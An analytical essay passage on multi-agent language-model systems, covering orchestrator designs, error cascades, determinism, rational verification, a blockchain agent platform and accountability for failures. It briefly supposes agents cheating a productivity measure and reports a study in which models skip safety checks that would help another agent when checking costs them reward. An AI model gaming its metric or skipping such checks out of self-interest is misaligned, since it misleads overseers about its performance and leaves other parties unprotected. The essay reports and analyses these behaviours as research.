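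Anthropic did make such a comparison for its research system. Each subagent explores a different aspect of a question and condenses its findings for the lead agent, according to the company's explanation, which Willison quoted in June 2025. The team of agents did 90.2% better than a single agent on Anthropic's internal tests, which is good evidence that an orchestrator can be useful. However, the team used about 15 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) as an ordinary chat, while a single agent used about four times as many. On one web-search test, the number of tokens alone explained about 80% of the variation in performance, so much of the gain may have come from using more tokens. Anthropic also warned in *How we built our multi agent research system* that the design was poorly suited to tasks with many dependencies, and that agents were "not yet great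 at coordinating and delegating" in real time. These warnings are close to La Malfa and colleagues' criticism, which Anthropic had good reason to play down.

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) compared one agent with several kinds of team on questions that require linking several facts. They gave each the same number of tokens for reasoning, so that none had the advantage of extra work. The single agent came first or statistically tied for first at every token budget except the smallest, which was too small for useful reasoning.

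They also explain why a team might do worse. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything available to the single agent, and M the messages that a team writes from C. Then I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M), where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The messages can lose information about the answer but can't add any. The argument assumes that the single agent uses C perfectly. Real models use long or cluttered text poorly, so Tran and Kiela expect a well-designed team to catch up on tasks that involve it. Anthropic's system handles this kind of task, since a broad search can turn up more text than one model can take in.

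The best evidence on whether to use an orchestrator or a group of equals comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and design, with the same tools and matched computing budgets. In the decentralised design, agents debated one another directly until they reached a consensus. The table gives the single agent's average success rate on five of the six tests, and the relative change with each kind of team.

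| Test | One agent | Orchestrator | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −41.5% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −3.1% | −5.4% |

Across six tests and every kind of team, the average change was −0.3%. The nature of the task mattered far more than who was in charge. In financial analysis, one agent could read the news while another went through company filings. In Minecraft, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item. The team with an orchestrator assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, so only the third agent's work was necessary. Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to make results worse once a single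 agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. They used models from 2025, and today's stronger models will exceed that rate on many more tasks.

These results bear on only some of the four drawbacks. Compared with a single agent, coordination added 285% overhead with an orchestrator and 263% without one, so removing the orchestrator saved little. Mistakes spread less with an orchestrator, because it could catch some of them before combining the results. The teams had at most four agents, too few to test whether an orchestrator becomes overloaded, and the experiment did not test what happens when the orchestrator breaks down. Loss of autonomy matters only if somebody needs the agents to be autonomous, and a user who wants a financial report probably doesn't.

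Agents that work as equals also have weaknesses. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which agents criticised one another's estimates until the one correct minority view disappeared. In another case, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones turned weak evidence into a confident probability because none of them had checked it.

The reply that orchestrators suffice has held up well for teams that serve one user, and often a single agent is enough. But the flatmates' agents serve two users. An orchestrator could still divide their errands, though both flatmates would have to trust it, and whoever ran it could favour one of them. The agents in Tran and Kiela's and Kim and colleagues' experiments all worked towards a shared goal, so the experiments didn't test how well orchestrators handle a conflict of interest. Classical researchers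 designed their negotiation protocols for such conflicts, and Wooldridge's case for reviving them is stronger here.

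## Reliability, trust and accountability among many agents

Agents that share a goal and understand each other can still fail together, because each one builds on what the others give it. According to NTU, Wooldridge pointed out in his January 2026 talk in Singapore that errors and misunderstandings can spread along loosely coupled chains of agents. In *Agentifying Agentic AI*, Dignum and Dignum (2025) explain why a wrong action can be worse than no action. An agent that can't find a suitable flight asks its user what to do. If it books the wrong flight instead, other agents may then book a hotel and a taxi for the wrong day. The user may notice only many steps later, and then somebody has to work out which actions to undo.

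### How errors spread

Small risks add up quickly. In a hypothetical job with ten independent steps, each with a 95% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If a checker catches and repairs 80% of the errors, the error rate per step falls from 5% to 1%, and the chance that all ten succeed rises to 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%.

Real agents break most of the assumptions in this calculation. For example, their steps are often not independent. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models make more errors when their history already contains some, and that showing a model less of its history helped. The problem may be shrinking, since *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) notes that the effect disappears when models reason before they answer. But that research was about a model's own mistakes, and an agent in a team also reads other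 agents' mistakes.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, placed one false claim in teams of agents and tracked how many came to rely on it. The count included agents that never repeated the claim but whose conclusions depended on it. In their model, β is the chance that an agent picks up the claim from a teammate whose output it reads, and δ is the rate at which agents drop it. A claim that few agents hold will start to spread if βρ(A) > δ, where ρ(A) is the spectral radius of the communication network, which is larger when the agents are more densely connected.

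For agents working as equals, Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.37 and δ at 0.025. If five such agents all read each other's messages, ρ(A) is 4, so βρ(A) is 1.48, about sixty times δ. The claim eventually reached about 98% of agents in this design and all of them in a design with a central hub.

The result for the hub seems to conflict with the finding by Kim and colleagues that an orchestrator limits errors. They calculated that, relative to a single agent, errors multiplied 17.2 times when agents worked separately without checks, 7.8 times when they debated as equals, and 4.4 times with an orchestrator. An orchestrator probably helps when it checks what it receives and does harm when it passes a false claim on to all the other agents. The 17.2 figure is also less alarming than it sounds, because error amplification did not significantly predict how well a team performed after they allowed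 for other measures of coordination.

Passing work along a chain can even improve it. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains in which each agent revised an answer with the earlier drafts in view. Over three agents, the score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 to 0.272. Factual accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the revisions may have removed some correct content. These agents were all reworking the same answer, whereas a hotel agent that receives a date from a flight agent has much less reason to reconsider it.

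The assumption about the checker is probably the weakest. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had three leading models from different companies pick the better of two answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. With that correlation, a second model would miss roughly 60% of the first one's errors. A checker that catches only 40% raises the chance of success in the ten-step example to about 74%, well short of 90%. This is a rough guide, because picking between two answers differs from checking another agent's work.

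Using a very different model as the checker can mean using a less accurate one. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models shared few errors with small open models, but the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time.

### Measuring emergent behaviour

A false belief that takes over a whole team is arguably emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour of a system that its parts do not show on their own. La Malfa and colleagues complain that researchers seldom measure emergent behaviour. They reviewed more than 60 papers from 2023 to 2025 that mention it in systems of language models, and found that only a few defined a clear metric. Most described the episodes the researchers found most notable. In one well-known project, agents lived in a simulated society, and a nudge to one of them led others into complex behaviour. In another, agents in Minecraft supposedly took steps towards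 a civilisation.

Wooldridge and his co-authors doubt that all of this is emergent. A capable model might do the same things without any interaction, because it has learned from human writing how people behave. They suggest separating outcomes that relate to the agents' existing goals from those that don't. For example, agents told to maximise productivity might find a way to cheat the measure of productivity, which relates to their existing goal, or they might start pursuing some other goal, which doesn't.

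They also present a reply to their complaint, that other sciences began with observation too. Biologists watched flocks and ant colonies, and economists watched market crashes, before anyone could explain them. This is a fair defence of early descriptive work, but it doesn't settle whether interaction between the agents caused the behaviour. Researchers could test that by running the same agents without contact and checking whether the behaviour still appears.

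False consensus among agents can be measured. Xie and colleagues declare one only if the share of agents relying on the claim stays above a set threshold for a set number of rounds. Another team can repeat that test and get a different answer, which is hard to do with an anecdote about a simulated village.

### Guarantees from unpredictable models

La Malfa and colleagues also object that language models are non-deterministic, meaning the same input can produce different outputs. A developer can write a safety procedure that always starts when a certain event occurs, but cannot guarantee that the model will then behave as intended. They add that many models' outputs vary even at temperature zero, where a model should always pick the most likely next token.

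Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain how a small variation in a model's output can grow into a larger difference in what an agent does. A model normally picks each token at random, in proportion to its probability. When a customer disputes a refund, a slightly different choice of tokens can lead a support agent to check the account in one run and refer the case to a human in another. Every later step then depends on which action the agent took.

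Engineers have since fixed part of this. In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab traced most of the variation at temperature zero to the way servers process requests in batches. The size of the batch changes the order of the arithmetic, which changes the rounding. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that fixing the order made a small model give identical outputs in 1,000 runs but reduced its throughput by about 61.5%. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how its developers built the method into software for serving models.

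Developers can therefore make a model's output repeatable, but Hydari and Iqbal note that an agent may still act differently between runs because web pages and databases change. A repeatable model will also make the same mistakes each time it gets the same input.

Some rules are better guaranteed outside the model. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of verification methods, gives the example **G**(¬auth ⇒ ¬access), which means that an agent that has not authenticated itself never has access to the data. Ordinary software can enforce this rule by blocking the request, whatever the model produces. Other properties can be stated only as probabilities, for instance that a run will end safely at least 99% of the time. The objection from La Malfa and colleagues still applies wherever a rule depends on the model's judgement, for example about whether a refund is fair.

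### Rational verification

Wooldridge had earlier helped develop rational verification, a way of proving properties of systems whose agents make their own choices. It extends model checking, in which a program establishes whether a property holds in every possible run of a system. When agents have their own goals, many possible runs are ones that no sensible agent would bring about. Rational verification therefore considers only the runs that can occur when the agents' strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy.

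Suppose the two flatmates' agents each choose whether to buy milk or leave it to the other. Each would rather not buy it if the other does, but would rather buy it than have the flat go without. If both or neither buy milk, either agent would do better by changing its choice alone. Leaving aside random choices, that leaves two equilibria, one where A buys the milk and one where B does. The property "the flat gets exactly one lot of milk" holds in every equilibrium, while "A buys the milk" holds in only one.

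*Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, including Wooldridge, 2020) presents EVE, a tool for answering such questions. The user supplies a model of the system, each agent's goal, and the property to check. The goals and the property are formulas in temporal logic, which can express "always" and "eventually". EVE checks whether the property holds in some equilibrium or in every one. It can also check whether an equilibrium exists.

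Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2022) explain in *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* that, with general temporal-logic goals, the time rational verification needs can grow doubly exponentially in the worst case, roughly as 2 to the power 2ⁿ for a problem of size n. That is about four billion steps when n is 5 and eighteen billion billion when n is 6. They proved that a useful restricted class of goals needs far less time, in some cases only polynomial time.

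No one seems to have published an application of rational verification to language-model agents. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports no known link between formal verification of multi-agent systems and checking that language-model agents follow negotiation protocols. Its own software checks individual messages as they arrive, which takes much less work than proving a property of every possible run. Some related research comes close. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (2026), a language model proposes strategies and a model checker verifies them. *Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games* (2025) defines an equilibrium over the prompts that players choose rather than their actions.

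The method is costly, and it also requires knowing what each agent wants. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested this with a game in which an agent can give up a reward to uncover a danger facing another agent. In one version, checking means giving up 0.35 in reward and paying a fee k, so a self-interested agent should check only if its share of the team's reward is above 0.35 + k. With a fee of 0.10, its share must exceed 45%.

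OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol behaved almost exactly like this. It never checked when its share was just below the boundary, and always did when it was just above. Fable 5 checked in 98% of the cases where doing so was against its own interest, although it understood the payoffs perfectly. In another version of the game, where its partner was also a language model instead of a script, it checked only 5.6% of the time once the fee reached 0.15, so a more generous goal doesn't easily explain its behavior. A proof about rational agents would describe Sol fairly well in this game, but it's unclear what goal the proof should assume for Fable 5.

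Malenfant's game is also relevant to the checker in the ten-step example. If checking uses one agent's resources and mainly benefits another, a rational agent may skip it, so the system's designer has to give it an incentive to check.

### What Fetch.ai's platform can establish

The Fetch.ai report, which Wooldridge wrote with company employees, proposes to build trust through the platform that agents run on. Its main example is a user who needs a fragile package taken from Cambridge to London by 5 p.m. A logistics agent invites bids from couriers' agents, and one offers to deliver by 4.30 for 25 FET, the platform's digital token.

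The logistics agent finds the couriers through a public registry on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. To register, an agent must prove that it holds the private key belonging to its address. Registrations expire, so a courier that has shut down will drop off the list unless somebody renews its entry. Owners can also link an agent to a web domain by placing a code in the domain's settings. An entry shows that somebody with the right key registered recently, and perhaps that the same person controls speedyvan.example, but not that the firm has a van.

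The courier's agent signs its bid with its private key, and the logistics agent verifies the signature. This proves that the bid came from the holder of the key and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the van can arrive by 4.30, since the signature would be just as valid if the courier's language model had invented that time. The signature makes it hard for the courier to deny having made the offer, but it doesn't settle who is liable for a late delivery.

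The platform also has typed message formats. A bid must give its price as a number and its arrival time as a whole number of minutes, so the software can reject a courier that answers "soon". Wooldridge and colleagues go too far when they write that this structure enforces a shared meaning, because two agents can both accept "30 minutes" when one counts from winning the bid and the other from collection. Classical researchers developed ontologies for this kind of problem, and a number format doesn't replace them.

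Registration costs a fee, which makes it more expensive to flood the registry with fake identities but doesn't show that a courier that pays it is honest. If the fee were 1 FET, a thousand fake couriers would cost 1,000 FET. That would deter somebody who hoped to steal one payment of 25 FET, but not somebody who expected to steal a hundred such payments.

The example relies on two further devices for honesty. An agent built on a language model reads public reviews of each courier and produces a trust score, so the system uses an unreliable component to decide whom to trust. The user's payment goes into escrow, and a program on the blockchain releases it once the delivery is confirmed. This protects the user from a courier that never turns up. But the program cannot detect whether a vase arrived in one piece, so the user still depends on whoever confirms the delivery.

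None of these devices protects an agent whose tools an attacker has tampered with, a danger that Wooldridge and colleagues acknowledge.

They criticise other frameworks for centralisation, yet Fetch.ai's own closed-source model, ASI:One, interprets the user's request, chooses the agents and relays the offers. Developers can bypass it and use the registry directly, so the foundation is decentralised. But the user with the package gains little from that, because a mistake by ASI:One would affect every later step. The delivery is a worked example, not a trial, so it shows how the parts fit together but not how often they prevent a loss.

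### Finding the fault and deciding who answers for it

If the package arrives broken or late, someone has to find out which agent went wrong. According to NTU's account of the Singapore event, the audience discussion after Wooldridge's talk covered how to locate the point of failure and support accountability, but the account does not attribute a solution to him.

Other researchers worked on the problem during 2026. It is harder than ordinary debugging because an agent can fail silently, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out, whereas a conventional program often stops with an error message. Researchers give a language model the record of a failed run and ask it which step caused the failure. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), every method was much worse at identifying the faulty step than the faulty agent.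 When a language model simply screened the records of one set of failures, it named the right agent 53% of the time and the right step 19% of the time. *DCFA* (2026) adds that existing methods get worse as the records get longer.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as the faulty step. Suppose one agent misreads the date of a meeting at step 2, and another buys a non-refundable ticket for the wrong day at step 7. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the faulty step as the earliest one whose error ultimately causes the failure, which is step 2. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) defines it as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable, which is step 7, because somebody could have corrected the date before then. The choice of definition therefore changes which agent is blamed. An engineer may want the first answer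 to repair the system, but a court might well ask why the agent that bought the ticket didn't check the date.

La Malfa and colleagues warn that an orchestrator built on a language model may lose track of who did what. They argue that these models tend to merge everything they have read, without separating what they know from what each other agent knows. Ordinary software can solve part of this by logging every message with its sender, but logs can miss the chain of delegation. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a case in which agent A gives a task to agent B, and B uses an outside service that returns sensitive data. The log records B's request but not that A started the task. Tracing who caused an outcome through such chains remains a largely unsolved problem.

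Even a perfect trace would establish only what caused a failure, not who is liable for it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes "liability firebreaks", points in the chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down or stop and ask its user for new authority. In the delivery example, the courier could accept liability for lateness when it bids. The user could then claim from the courier without knowing whether a traffic service or a route planner had made the mistake. An agent can't be sued, though, so a person or company would have to be legally responsible for its promise.

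Without such an arrangement, it may not be obvious whom to hold responsible. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) observes that an orchestrator has formal authority but sees little of its subagents' reasoning, while each subagent controls its own actions but lacks the wider context. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that a chain of responsibility among many agents may not end at a single point. Standards bodies have begun with easier questions. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), the US standards institute NIST announced an initiative on AI agents in February that prioritises identity, authorisation and security.

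Wooldridge's best-known warning from this period is about AI in general, not teams of agents. In March 2026 he told New Zealand's public radio that commercial pressure to get AI products to market would lead to a major disaster that could permanently damage public trust. His examples, reported in RNZ's *Oxford professor's AI disaster warning* (2026), were a lethal software update for self-driving vehicles and an AI-driven breach of airline systems. The report gives neither a date nor a probability for his prediction, which makes it hard to test. But his vehicle example shares a feature with the models that Hossain and colleagues studied. A faulty update would reach every car at once, so the cars would all make the same mistake and none could serve as a check on the others.
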